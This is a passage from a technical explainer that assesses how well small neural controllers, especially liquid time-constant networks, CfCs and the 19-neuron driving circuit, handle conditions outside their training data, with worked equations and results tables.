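# Small neural network controllers for cars, drones and aircraft: how well they work beyond their training data

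## What small neural controllers do and what counts as beyond the training data

A neural network controller is software that turns a vehicle's sensor readings, or estimates computed from them, into commands such as a steering angle or a rotor speed. A conventional controller does the same job with equations of motion that engineers write and tune. For a network, a training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of weights until the outputs match recorded examples or score well in simulation.

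Most neural networks that drive cars in current research are large, but a few controllers are tiny. One steered a car with 19 neurons after its image-processing layers, and the system in *MonoRace* (2026) flew a racing drone with three layers of 64 neurons. The field also began with small networks. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) trace their road-following system back to ALVINN, a 1989 vehicle whose network had 30 hidden neurons (neurons between input and output).

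The makers of today's small controllers say that these are efficient and that they keep a vehicle reliable in conditions absent from the training data, which engineers call out of distribution. They attribute this reliability to small size, and in particular to the "liquid" design, whose neurons respond faster or slower depending on their input. The term "out of distribution" covers very different situations, and the evidence for the reliability claim comes from very different tests.

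### From a camera frame to the motors

Hanover, Loquercio and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Drone Racing*, describe the classical arrangement as perception, planning and control. A drone's camera delivers about 30 frames a second, and an inertial sensor reports acceleration and rotation more often than that. State estimation combines the two to estimate the drone's position, orientation and velocity. The inertial readings track motion between frames but drift badly within a few seconds. The camera corrects this drift except in poor light, in front of blank surfaces or when motion blurs the image. Planning uses the estimate to produce a path, and control compares the path with the drone's actual state and issues a command, often a total thrust and a rate of rotation. A fast low-level controller, the inner loop, then works out what each motor must do. This last step is also imprecise, because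 on most multicopters the same throttle command gives a different rotor speed as the battery voltage falls.

A network can handle one or more consecutive steps in this chain. In *Deep Drone Racing* (2018), it handles only perception and passes a waypoint to a conventional planner. NVIDIA's PilotNet handles perception and planning, turning pixels into a desired path that a separate controller follows. An early version produced a steering angle, but Bojarski and colleagues dropped that design partly because a car's path also depends on its dynamics, the road surface and the road's sideways slope. The racing network takes state estimates instead of pixels.

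In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) replaced most of the control chain on a commercial quadcopter with neural networks. Convolutional layers, which process the image, reduce each frame of 256 by 144 pixels to 128 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier frames, turns those numbers into desired velocities. The manufacturer's flight controller, which users cannot open or modify, then sets the four rotor speeds, so it is partly responsible for how steadily the drone flies in a gust.

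### Conventional control and learned control

The simplest conventional controller is PID (proportional-integral-derivative). It works on a single error, such as the distance *e* from the lane centre, and computes the command as K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt. The first term steers harder the further the car is from the centre. The integral term builds up under a steady push, such as a crosswind, until it cancels the push, and the derivative term damps the swing back. An engineer tunes the three gains, K₁, K₂ and K₃, and needs no detailed model of the vehicle. However, PID does not plan ahead, and gains that suit one speed may cause oscillation at another.

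Model predictive control does look ahead. At every step, it uses a model of the vehicle to search for the sequence of commands over the next second or so that minimizes a penalty (time lost, distance from the path) without breaking limits such as maximum thrust. It applies only the first command, then takes a new measurement and repeats the search. This takes far more computing than PID, and how well it works depends on how accurate the model is.

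In imitation learning, engineers record an expert, pair each observation with the expert's command, and adjust the network to reduce the average difference between its output and that command. This requires neither gains nor a vehicle model. Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network acts, usually in simulation, and training favours actions that earn a higher numerical reward, such as progress along a track minus a penalty for crashing. Training therefore includes the consequences of the network's own errors. The weakness of this method is that the simulator differs from the real vehicle. Engineers commonly address this with domain randomization, varying the simulator's physics or images so that the real world falls within the range of variation.

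### Why small errors grow

An open-loop test feeds a controller recorded data and scores the commands it outputs. In a closed-loop test, those commands move the vehicle, which changes what the sensors pick up next.

A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm on either side. Suppose it has a wheelbase of 2.7 m and travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its controller turns the front wheels 0.1° too far to the left in every frame. This constant error bends the car's path into an arc. If nothing corrects it, the car is 13 cm off centre after one second and 52 cm after two, and it reaches the line after about 2.6 seconds. The controller still looks excellent on recorded data, because every frame comes from a human who stayed in the centre, so the error stays at 0.1°. If the error instead alternated between left and right in successive frames, its average size on the recording would be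 identical, but at 30 frames a second the car would drift by only about a centimetre in the same 2.6 seconds.

A good controller would detect the offset and steer back. A network trained to imitate only centred driving was given no examples of steering back. After two seconds, the car in this example also points 1.5° away from the road, so its camera records a view that is not in the training set.

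Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound, which two of them had proved earlier. If a network errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visited, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can reach T²ε, because one early error can leave the vehicle in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps. At one error per 10,000 frames, a ten-second drive of 300 frames would have 0.03 expected mistakes if errors stayed independent, but the bound allows up to 9. This is a worst case, and errors compound less in many tasks.

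The worst case is harsher for continuous commands such as steering and thrust. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that damp out disturbances on their own. Their theorem covers smooth, deterministic controllers that depend only on the current state and learn only from recordings of an expert. Controllers that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, as can plain imitation when the recordings cover a wide enough range of possible states. The theorem doesn't cover recurrent networks, because they have memory, so it doesn't establish how fast their errors grow.

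In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks in a driving simulator and compared their steering error on recorded frames with the share of trips they completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between the two measures had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two networks had similar accuracy on recordings, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. When the test recordings also included frames from cameras facing 30° to each side, the magnitude rose to 0.77, presumably because those frames resemble what a car's camera would record as the car strayed off course.

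Large models have the same problem. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns. Plans made from recorded frames succeeded in 86–95% of cases, but when the same models drove by themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed only 9–68% of turns, even though the pass rule was more lenient. One model's planned route left a 1 m corridor around the human driver's path in 2–3% of junction frames when it started from recorded positions, and in 12% when it started from positions it had reached by itself. Rotating the car 4° toward that model's weaker side at the junction entry made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed.

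The remedies add examples of recovery to the training data. An early NVIDIA test robot drifted off a path after a few tens of metres. Its training images simulated sideways shifts of the camera but not rotations, and the robot stayed on the path once Bojarski and colleagues added rotated views. Ross and colleagues propose a more general method, DAgger, in which the network drives, the expert labels the situations it gets into, and the network is retrained on everything collected so far. Gao and colleagues applied DAgger to a lane-keeping model that initially passed 19% of turns in one simulator. Further training on driving logs raised the pass rate to 51%, and DAgger raised it to 76%.

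Closed-loop simulation can also mislead. NVIDIA's simulator warped recorded video to imitate a car away from its original path. In 2019, the network's scores in the simulator kept rising while its driving on real roads became less stable. The team eventually found that the network had relied on traces of the warping instead of on the road.

### Five ways to leave the training data

A claim that a controller works out of distribution means little without knowing what changed from the training data. Five kinds of change appear repeatedly in experiments on small controllers.

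The most familiar change is in scenery, where the task stays the same but the surroundings differ. At a 2017 trade show, the organisers changed the fencing and banners around PilotNet's demonstration course, and the car stopped keeping to its lanes until engineers retrained the network on the spot. Image noise changes the pixels but not the scene, through sensor grain, brightness or contrast. A change of task geometry moves or hides the object that matters to the task. For example, a chair 30 m away covers a ninth of the image area it covers at 10 m, and a curtain may hide half of it.

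Changes in vehicle dynamics or wind, such as a heavier load, a wet road or a gust, can alter the effect of a command while the image looks ordinary. A network that receives only pixels can detect this only from how later images move. Changes in timing are the least visible. At 20 m/s, a car covers 67 cm between frames at 30 frames a second and 1.33 m at 15. If a recurrent network assumes a fixed time step and was trained at 30 frames a second, the scene at 15 appears to move twice as fast as in its training examples.

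A controller that handles one of these shifts may fail on another. Chahine and colleagues tested an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with a gated memory, alongside their liquid networks. On recorded frames with artificial noise and altered brightness or contrast, its outputs were among the steadiest after those of the liquid networks. In flight, it reached the target in 92.5% of 40 attempts in another part of the training woods, but in only 27.5% of 40 attempts on a brick patio with other chairs nearby. The noise test and the flights are not directly comparable, because the noise test was open-loop and the flights were closed-loop. Light and wind also varied between flights, so each success rate reflects several shifts at once.

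### What "small" counts, and what it may cost

A network's size can be reported as a number of neurons, synapses or parameters, or in kilobytes. Neurons combine inputs into an output, synapses are the connections between neurons, and parameters are all the numbers that training adjusts. The size in kilobytes depends on how precisely the computer stores those numbers. A hypothetical network with 20 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and 4 outputs could accurately be described as having 192 hidden neurons, 9,728 synapses or 9,924 parameters. It would occupy about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter, or 10 at one byte. In liquid networks, each synapse carries several parameters, so a synapse count understates their size more than it would for an ordinary network.

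The larger omission is the front end, because the neuron count for a camera-driven controller usually covers only the last few steps of the computation. Chahine and colleagues describe networks with "fewer than two dozen" liquid neurons, which receive their input from convolutional layers. One ordinary convolutional layer in the networks that Codevilla and colleagues trained turns 128 channels into 256 with filters of 3 by 3 pixels. It therefore has 294,912 weights, about thirty times as many parameters as the entire invented network.

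Engineers have good reasons to want those steps to be small, preferably all of them. A drone has little power to spare for computing, and a late command acts on a situation that has already changed. Computation also grows quickly with image resolution. At NVIDIA, five times the resolution in each direction would have meant 25 times the work. Small networks are also easier to inspect, since a person can plot the activity of 19 neurons and look at every curve. Proving mathematically that a network behaves acceptably for every input in a range becomes much harder as the number of neurons grows. Bojarski and colleagues are sceptical about inspection, at least for road driving, because they think the task itself is complex and that high performance means giving up fine-grained explanation.

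One theoretical result, however, counts against small networks. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a network with *p* parameters fits *n* noisy examples of dimension *d* more closely than the noise warrants, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors and terms for the noise. With *p* near *n*, the network can fit the data but must react sharply to some small changes in input. Keeping the constant low takes around *n × d* parameters. Training a large network and compressing it into a small one is not a practical way to avoid the bound.

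The authors call their reading of the law for real images "highly speculative". The 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset have 784 pixels each but vary in far fewer independent ways. If the number of these ways, the effective dimension, is between 15 and 150, the law requires one to ten million parameters. In experiments, robust accuracy appeared somewhere between 200,000 and three million parameters. The result also depends on an assumption about how the data are spread out (isoperimetry). *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that without this assumption, a number of parameters on the order of *n*, the number of training examples, may be enough.

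Chahine and colleagues cite the law as a reason to expect robustness from large models, and offer liquid networks as the alternative for drones that cannot carry such models. The law supports this expectation less than their use of it suggests, because it gives the minimum size needed for robust fitting but does not guarantee that training a network of that size will make it robust. Bubeck and Sellke note that the conclusion may not hold if training stops before the network fits the noise. The law also concerns small changes to the input, so it is much more relevant to image noise than to a new landscape or a gust.

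How much this matters depends heavily on the controller's input. A colour frame of 256 by 144 pixels contains 110,592 numbers, though its effective dimension is surely far lower. The drone state in the equations Hanover and colleagues present has 17 numbers.

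## How liquid neurons compute

A neuron in an ordinary feedforward network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum, so it has no memory. A liquid neuron has a state, a number that rises and falls over time. Its input changes both the value the state moves toward and how fast it moves.

### One neuron by hand

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, start from a textbook model of a nerve cell that does not fire spikes. Charge leaks out of the cell, and synapses push its voltage *x* up or down:

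dx/dt = −x/τ + S

The time constant τ is the time the state takes to fall to about 37% of its value when nothing comes in. S is the push from the synapses, which the liquid design sets to f·(A − x). Here *f* measures how strongly the synapse is active. It depends on the network's input and on the states of other neurons, usually through an S-shaped curve multiplied by a weight. *A* is a learned constant, the level towards which the synapse pulls the state. Substituting S gives the equation of the liquid time-constant network, or LTC:

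dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)·x + f·A

The activity *f* drives the state towards *A* in the last term and adds to the leak in the bracket. The neuron's effective time constant is therefore τ/(1 + τf), which shrinks as the input gets stronger.

For a neuron with τ = 1 s and A = 1, setting f = 0 gives dx/dt = −x. The time constant is 1 s, so a state of 0.8 falls to 0.29 after one second. With f = 4, the equation becomes dx/dt = −5x + 4. The time constant drops to 0.2 s, and the state settles at 0.8, where the right-hand side is zero. Starting from zero, it reaches 0.51 after 0.2 s and 0.76 after 0.6 s. The state therefore rises in a fraction of a second when the signal is strong and decays over several seconds after the signal ends. In an older design, the continuous-time recurrent network, f is simply added to the leak (dx/dt = −x/τ + f). With f = 0.8, that neuron would also settle at 0.8, but its state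 would rise as slowly as it falls.

In a neuron with a single synapse, *f* sets both how fast the neuron responds and the level it settles at, so the neuron cannot move quickly towards a low value. With *f* = 1, for example, it settles at 0.5 with a time constant of 0.5 s. Real networks avoid this limit by giving each synapse its own *f* and *A*. Two synapses with *f* = 2 each, one pulling towards 1 and the other towards −1, would bring the neuron to 0 with a time constant of 0.2 s.

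A computer has to advance the equation in steps, and the obvious method fails easily. If it multiplies the current slope by a step of 0.5 s, the neuron with f = 4 goes from 0 to 2, then to −1, then to 3.5. Hasani and colleagues instead use a rule that they call a fused solver:

x_new = (x + Δt·f·A) / (1 + Δt·(1/τ + f))

With the same step, this gives 0.57, then 0.73, and approaches 0.8 without overshooting. The network repeats the calculation several times for each input, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of repeats.

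### A bounded state and an unstable vehicle

If the state of the neuron above starts between 0 and 1, it stays in that range. At x = 1 the synapse has no effect and only the leak acts, so the state falls. At x = 0 the leak is zero and the synapse can only raise the state. Hasani and colleagues prove more generally that a neuron's state stays between the lowest and highest *A* among its synapses, with zero included in the range. Its time constant stays between τ/(1 + τW) and τ, where W is the synaptic weight. Both ranges hold even if the inputs grow without limit.

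The proof assumes that *f* is never negative. If it is, the leak can turn into growth. For example, with τ = 2 s and *f* held at −0.9, the neuron's distance from its balance point increases by 49% every second. The assumption matters because Hasani and colleagues illustrate their solver with the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that ranges from −1 to 1.

A bounded state keeps the command within limits, but the effects of successive commands on a vehicle add up. A constant steering error of only 0.1° is enough to take a car out of its lane. A drone that accelerates towards a target in proportion to its distance from it, with no damping, swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. If the neuron that represents the distance lags slightly, each swing is wider than the last, even though the neuron's state stays within its bounds.

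Stability is therefore a property of the network and the vehicle together. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) treats a recurrent network and its task as one system, described by a single matrix. In continuous time, the system is stable only if every eigenvalue of that matrix has a negative real part, so that every pattern of motion dies away. When the researchers trained a continuous-time network on a task in which commands set an acceleration, the eigenvalues zigzagged towards stability and reached it only late in training. Proving stability for a real vehicle would require a model of the vehicle as well as the network.

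### From a worm's reflex to a wiring plan

The LTC equation does not specify which neurons connect to which, so the designers based the wiring on that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long whose nervous system biologists have mapped. When someone taps its dish, the worm moves forwards or backwards. *SIM-CE* (2017), a simulator of the worm's nervous system, models the circuit behind this reflex with 8 neurons and almost 360 synapses. Touch neurons excite interneurons, which pass the signal to command neurons for forward or backward movement. In the simulation, a touch near the head activated the backward command neuron and suppressed the forward one.

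The early controllers used this circuit itself. In *Worm-level Control through Search-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lechner, Grosu and Hasani kept the circuit's wiring and searched for neuron and synapse settings that would balance an inverted pendulum. They report that it did as well as existing control and machine-learning methods. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), a circuit with settings learned in simulation parked a real rover along a predefined path. The number of neurons depends on how the modellers group them. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018) lists four sensory neurons, four classes of interneuron and two groups of motor neurons, and counts the command neurons as interneurons.

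The neural circuit policy, or NCP, keeps the order of these layers but not the worm's connections. Sensory neurons receive numbers from the convolutional front end and feed interneurons, which feed command neurons. Motor neurons then produce the output, such as a steering value. Each neuron connects to only some of those in the next layer, and the command neurons also connect to one another, which gives the network an extra source of memory. The designers choose the size of each layer and fix the sparse connections before training, which then adjusts the synapses that exist, so evolution tuned very little of what an NCP uses to steer a car. The layout taken from the worm is plausible, but experiments must determine whether it helps.

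### Replacing the equation with a formula

Solving a differential equation at every frame is slow. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, looked for a formula that gives the state directly, and called the resulting network a CfC. They begin with one neuron that has one input and no connection to itself, and write *w* for 1/τ. Its equation is linear in *x*, but the solution contains two nested integrals. To remove one of them, they change the last term from f·A to (w + f)·A, which gives

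dx/dt = −(w + f)·(x − A)

This makes the mathematics symmetrical but changes where the neuron settles. The worked example now settles at 1 whatever the input, whereas the original settles at 0.8 with f = 4 and at 0 with no input. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) builds on the same assumption.

The solution of the changed equation still contains the integral of *f* over everything the neuron has received so far. Hasani and colleagues replace that integral with the current value of *f* multiplied by the elapsed time *t*, and add a correcting factor:

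x(t) ≈ (x₀ − A)·e^(−[w + f(I)]·t)·f(−I) + A

Here x₀ is the starting state and *I* the input. They prove that the error is at most |x₀ − A|·e^(−wt), and that no smaller bound holds for every input. This bound is small after a long time but not after a short one. With w = 1 per second, it is 5% of the gap between x₀ and *A* after three seconds, but 97% of the gap after one frame at 30 frames a second. At t = 0 the formula should return x₀, but if f(−I) is 0.5 it returns the point halfway between x₀ and *A*. The bound also measures the formula's error against the changed equation, not the original LTC.

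Hasani and colleagues tested the formula with the learned settings of the 19-neuron driving network. The formula's values for the output neuron followed the solver's with a mean squared error of 0.006, which is good evidence that the formula works for that network on those drives. According to the 2026 review *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, later researchers found an exact closed form for the LTC and a recursive way to compute it to any chosen precision.

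The CfC itself moves further from the equation. The exponential in the formula shrinks so fast that the training signal fades with it, so Hasani and colleagues replace it with a sigmoid σ, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that changes more gently. They also replace the constants with small learned networks, called heads, which share their first layers:

x = σ(−f·t)·g + [1 − σ(−f·t)]·h

All three heads, *f*, *g* and *h*, take the current input and the previous state. The sigmoid gate mixes *g* and *h*, and *f* determines how the mixture changes with time. τ and *A* no longer appear, so the LTC's boundedness proof does not apply. But the state lies between *g* and *h*, so it is bounded if they are.

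These replacements contribute much of the CfC's accuracy. Hasani and colleagues also trained a version that stays close to the approximate solution and keeps the exponential and the constants. It predicted deaths in intensive care no better than the LTC did and far worse than the full CfC. It also did worse than the CfC on the other two irregular tasks described below. The CfC's strong results are therefore weak evidence about the original neuron equation.

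### How different is it from a gated network?

Ordinary recurrent networks such as the LSTM also use gates. The simplest common type, the gated recurrent unit, calculates a new candidate state and mixes it with the old one, using a learned gate to set the proportions. One step of the LTC's fused solver has exactly this form:

x_new = k·x + (1 − k)·x*, where k = 1/(1 + Δt·(1/τ + f)) and x* = f·A/(1/τ + f)

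The proportion *k* is the gate, and x* is the level where the neuron would settle. At 30 frames a second, the example neuron keeps 97% of its old state per step when *f* = 0 and 86% when *f* = 4. The gated recurrent unit learns its gate and candidate with separate weights, while the LTC derives both from the same *f*. An LTC is therefore a more constrained gated network, which may help when data are scarce but hurt when the task requires a more flexible model.

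A CfC computes its new state by mixing two new candidates, and the old state affects the result only as an input to the heads. An LSTM carries part of its old memory forward directly, which helps it remember over long periods. CfCs and LTCs are both weaker at this, and Hasani and colleagues recommend combining a CfC with an LSTM for tasks that depend on events far in the past.

In open-loop tests in 2020, the LTC had the best score, averaged over five training runs, on four of seven prediction tasks. Some margins were large, such as a squared error of 0.099 against the LSTM's 0.169 on road traffic. Others were tiny, such as 94.63% accuracy against 94.54% for a continuous-time recurrent network at detecting whether a room was occupied. The LSTM was better at recognising handwritten digits.

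### What elapsed time adds

Liquid neurons differ more clearly from an ordinary gated network when frames arrive at irregular intervals. The gated network applies the same rule at every frame, whether 33 or 67 milliseconds have passed since the last one. Under the exact solution, the example neuron with f = 4 keeps 85% of its distance from the settling point after 33 milliseconds and 72% after 67. Since 72% is 85% squared, a dropped frame leaves the neuron in the same place as two frames with the same input.

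A CfC also receives the elapsed time, but its formula doesn't guarantee that one long step gives the same result as two short ones, so the network has to learn from training how to use that time. *MTLiquid* (2026), which applies CfCs to health monitoring, describes time as simply another input to the gate. An ordinary recurrent network can take the same input. If a camera delivers frames at a constant rate and drops none, elapsed time adds no information.

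Hasani and colleagues tested the networks on three kinds of irregular data. In the first, a network read a stream of bits, recorded only when the value changed, and computed their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd. In the second, it predicted deaths among 8,000 intensive-care patients from scattered measurements. In the third, it predicted the next position of a simulated walking figure. The table includes two gated networks adapted to irregular data, GRU-D and Phased LSTM, and the ODE-RNN, which solves a differential equation between observations. Times are in minutes per pass through the training data.

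| Network | Bits: accuracy | Time | Patients: AUC (0.5 is chance) | Time | Walker: squared error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC | 49.1% | 2.67 | 0.648 | 0.5 | 0.662 | 0.78 |
| CfC | 99.4% | 0.75 | 0.839 | 0.1 | 0.643 | 0.08 |
| ODE-RNN | 51.2% | 4.11 | 0.833 | 16.5 | 1.904 | 0.79 |
| GRU-D | 97.9% | 0.58 | 0.818 | 0.7 | 1.090 | 0.11 |
| Phased LSTM | 80.3% | 1.22 | 0.836 | 0.3 | 1.063 | 0.25 |

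A continuous-time equation is not enough on its own to handle irregular data. The LTC solved the bit task perfectly when the bits arrived at equal intervals, but did no better than guessing when they arrived at irregular ones. The CfC did well on all three tasks, but GRU-D came close on the bit task and Phased LSTM almost matched it on the patient task. The CfC was far ahead of both only on the walking-figure task.

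According to the summary of the CfC paper, CfCs are one to five orders of magnitude faster than equation-based networks. In these tests, the CfC trained 4 to 10 times faster than the LTC and 5 to 165 times faster than the ODE-RNN. The largest ratio is uncertain because it depends on a time rounded to 0.1 minutes. GRU-D trained faster than the CfC in the test on bits. For a vehicle, it matters more that a CfC needs one calculation per frame instead of several solver steps.

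Speed also made larger networks practical. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* describes a family of "liquid-inspired" models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters, so a network called "liquid" is no longer necessarily small.

### The causal argument

Liquid networks might also handle new surroundings better because they learn what causes the right action. *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument most fully. The argument concerns interventions, in which someone changes a variable from outside instead of only observing it. A causal model should predict what happens after an intervention, even one that never occurred in its data.

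Their reference point is the dynamic causal model, which neuroscientists use to estimate how brain regions influence one another. In its simple form, with an input *I*, it is

dx/dt = (D + B·I)·x + C·I

*D* describes the fixed influences among the regions, *B* how the input changes those influences, and *C* how the input drives the regions directly. Vorbach and colleagues call changes through *B* internal interventions and changes through *C* external ones.

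They then prove that if *f* has a finite Lipschitz constant, each starting state of the LTC leads to exactly one future. The proof relies on an earlier result that also requires *f* to be bounded. Next, they differentiate the LTC equation and find terms that correspond to *B* and *C*. With f = tanh(W_r·x + W·I + b), the direct effect of the input at x = 0 is W·(1 − f²)·A. Because the learned weights set both terms, they conclude that the LTC is a dynamic causal model. They add that a solver can trace the unique solution backwards during training, and infer that training helps the network learn the causal mapping.

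To test this, they recorded an automatic pilot flying a simulated drone through photorealistic scenery in clear weather. The drone flew to a red cube, chased a moving one, or followed a series of cubes in a task called hiking. Four recurrent networks with 32 neurons each learned to imitate the pilot, using the same 16,168-parameter front-end design. They also compared a convolutional network (CNN), which has no memory. The table gives success rates over 50 closed-loop trials per condition. CT-GRU is a continuous-time gated network.

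| Task and condition | NCP | LSTM | CT-GRU | ODE-RNN | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cube, clear | 48% | 24% | 40% | 18% | 36% |
| Fixed cube, fog | 40% | 22% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Fixed cube, light rain | 52% | 22% | 60% | 18% | 32% |
| Fixed cube, heavy rain | 60% | 4% | 32% | 2% | 2% |
| Fixed cube, view blocked at times | 32% | 20% | 28% | 24% | 4% |
| Moving cube, clear | 78% | 66% | 38% | 52% | 50% |
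| Moving cube, fog | 52% | 62% | 36% | 42% | 42% |
| Moving cube, light rain | 84% | 56% | 48% | 62% | 54% |
| Moving cube, heavy rain | 54% | 44% | 42% | 44% | 28% |
| Hiking, clear | 30% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The NCP did best in eight of the ten conditions. With 50 trials, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so its lead over the CT-GRU on the fixed cube in clear weather could easily be due to chance. Its leads in hiking and in heavy rain with a fixed cube are much less likely to be. Vorbach and colleagues write that heavy rain reduced every network's performance, but the NCP's rate with the fixed cube rose from 48% to 60%, an increase that could also be due to chance.

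Choosing a network by its scores on recorded flights would have led to the wrong choice. In the forest version of the hiking task, the ODE-RNN matched the pilot's directions better than the NCP did, with a loss of −0.896 against −0.676, where −1 is perfect, but it completed only 4% of its flights.

### Does the form find the causes?

These results support the NCP as a controller in this simulator more than they support the causal explanation. Suppose that in every demonstration the cube's shadow appears in the same position relative to the cube in the image. A neuron could respond to the cube with weight 1 and the shadow with weight 0, or the other way round. If the two signals are equal in every training frame, both versions give the same outputs and the same training errors. Both are LTCs and both satisfy the proof, but on a cloudy day, when the cube casts no shadow, only the version that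 responds to the cube itself would find it. The equation does not determine which version training produces, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help.

The simulated flights could allow a similar confusion. The pilot kept the camera facing the target during the recordings, so a network could learn to respond partly to whatever lies near the middle of the image. Vorbach and colleagues address this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a network's features. The maps centred on the cube for the NCP but not for the other networks. This evidence is suggestive, but moving or removing the cube while keeping everything else the same would be a more direct test. Rain and fog change the whole image, so testing with them doesn't isolate the cube's effect.

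The proof also does not distinguish liquid networks from the others. Vorbach and colleagues argue that neural ODEs, networks that output the rate of change of their own state, cannot account for external interventions because their equation has no input term. But Hasani and colleagues wrote the neural ODE with an input term in 2020, and a network that steers by camera must have one. Differentiating the older continuous-time recurrent network, dx/dt = −x/τ + tanh(W_r·x + W·I + b), also gives non-zero terms for *B* and *C*, so by this test it too has the form of a dynamic causal model. Vorbach and colleagues say that the LSTM has no direct theoretical link to these models, which leaves open whether it can learn causes.

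Vorbach and colleagues made some of these claims more cautiously in the conference version. They wrote in the preprint that LTC-based networks completed the tasks "by capturing the true causation of the tasks", but left those words out of the published text. The causal case is also weaker for CfCs, since Hasani and colleagues speculate that inferring causality may be easier with the original differential equation than with the CfC formula. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) notes that researchers have tested most causal navigation methods, including continuous-time networks, only in simulation.

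Even in simulation, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the liquid equation, because the NCP differed from the other models in both its neurons and its sparse, layered wiring. Vorbach and colleagues did not include a network with the same wiring but fixed time constants, which would have shown how much the changing time constant contributed.

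## The 19-neuron network that steered a car

Neural networks had been steering vehicles from camera images for three decades before a liquid network drove a real car. According to Bojarski and colleagues, DAVE came between ALVINN and PilotNet. It was a model car 50 cm long that the US defence research agency DARPA funded in 2003. DAVE's convolutional network learned from a person driving by remote control. It could drive some tens of metres across a construction site strewn with debris, but it tended to steer towards the sun when the sun was low. In 2016, PilotNet applied the same approach to a full-size car. The network steered while adaptive cruise control handled the speed, and after a day on private roads the car drove a twisting, badly paved public road nearby. By mid-2020, the best version averaged about 500 km of highway between human takeovers, using one front camera.

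In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) replaced the last part of this computation with 19 liquid neurons, which receive 32 numbers from a convolutional front end and have 253 synapses. The NVIDIA-style network they used for comparison ends in layers with 1,100 neurons. They claim that their network generalises better, resists disturbances better and is easier to interpret than much larger networks. Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), describes the experiments in detail.

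### From 46,800 numbers to one

Each camera frame measured 200 by 78 pixels in three colours, or 46,800 numbers. Five convolutional layers reduced it to eight small maps, and four weighted sums of each map gave the 32 features. These entered a neural circuit policy (NCP) with 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron. The count of 19 excludes the 32 sensory neurons, which only pass the features on. The neurons updated 180 times a second, with six solver steps per frame at 30 frames a second.

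The motor neuron's output was the curvature *y* of the desired path, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. Like NVIDIA's engineers, the team had the network predict the path instead of the steering angle. For training, they calculated the curvature a human had driven by dividing the car's rate of rotation by its speed. When the network drove, a formula converted its output into an angle for the steering wheel:

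angle = K · arctan(L · y)

K is the ratio of the steering wheel's angle to the front wheels' angle, and L is the distance between the car's axles. A bend with a radius of 50 m has a curvature of 0.02 per metre. On that bend, a car with K = 15 and L = 2.7 m needs its front wheels turned 3.1° and its steering wheel turned 46°.

The table compares the NCP with the three other networks that drove the car. The CT-RNN is a continuous-time recurrent network with fixed time constants, and the CNN is the team's adaptation of NVIDIA's early network. The totals for the recurrent networks include both the front end and the control part.

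| Network | Control neurons | Synapses | Parameters in control part | Parameters in front end | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 19 | 253 | 1,065 | 79,420 | 80,485 |
| CT-RNN | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 | 79,420 | 85,693 |
| LSTM | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 | 79,420 | 104,317 |
| CNN | 1,100 | – | – | – | 5,068,900 |

The 19 neurons therefore account for 1.3% of the network's parameters. In *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from IST Austria, one of the institutes involved, Lechner says the whole network has 75,000 parameters, slightly fewer than in the thesis.

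The whole NCP network is 63 times smaller than the CNN, but only 6% smaller than the CT-RNN network and 23% smaller than the LSTM network. According to the layer sizes in the thesis, about 4.9 million of the CNN's 5.1 million parameters connect its last image layer to the next 1,000 neurons. All three recurrent networks avoid those connections by first reducing the image to 32 features. Replacing the NCP with an ordinary recurrent network would therefore keep nearly all of the 63-fold reduction in size.

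Some published sparsity ratios also look too large. Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives* (2020), a news report on the article, describes the NCP's control part as 970 times sparser than the LSTM's and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN's. Analytics India Magazine repeats both figures. The synapse counts in the table give ratios of 97 and 24.

Shrinking the control part saves little computing. The front end needs roughly 40 million multiplications per frame and the LSTM about 25,000, so even a replacement for the LSTM that needed no multiplications would reduce the total by less than 0.1%.

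### Recorded driving on public roads

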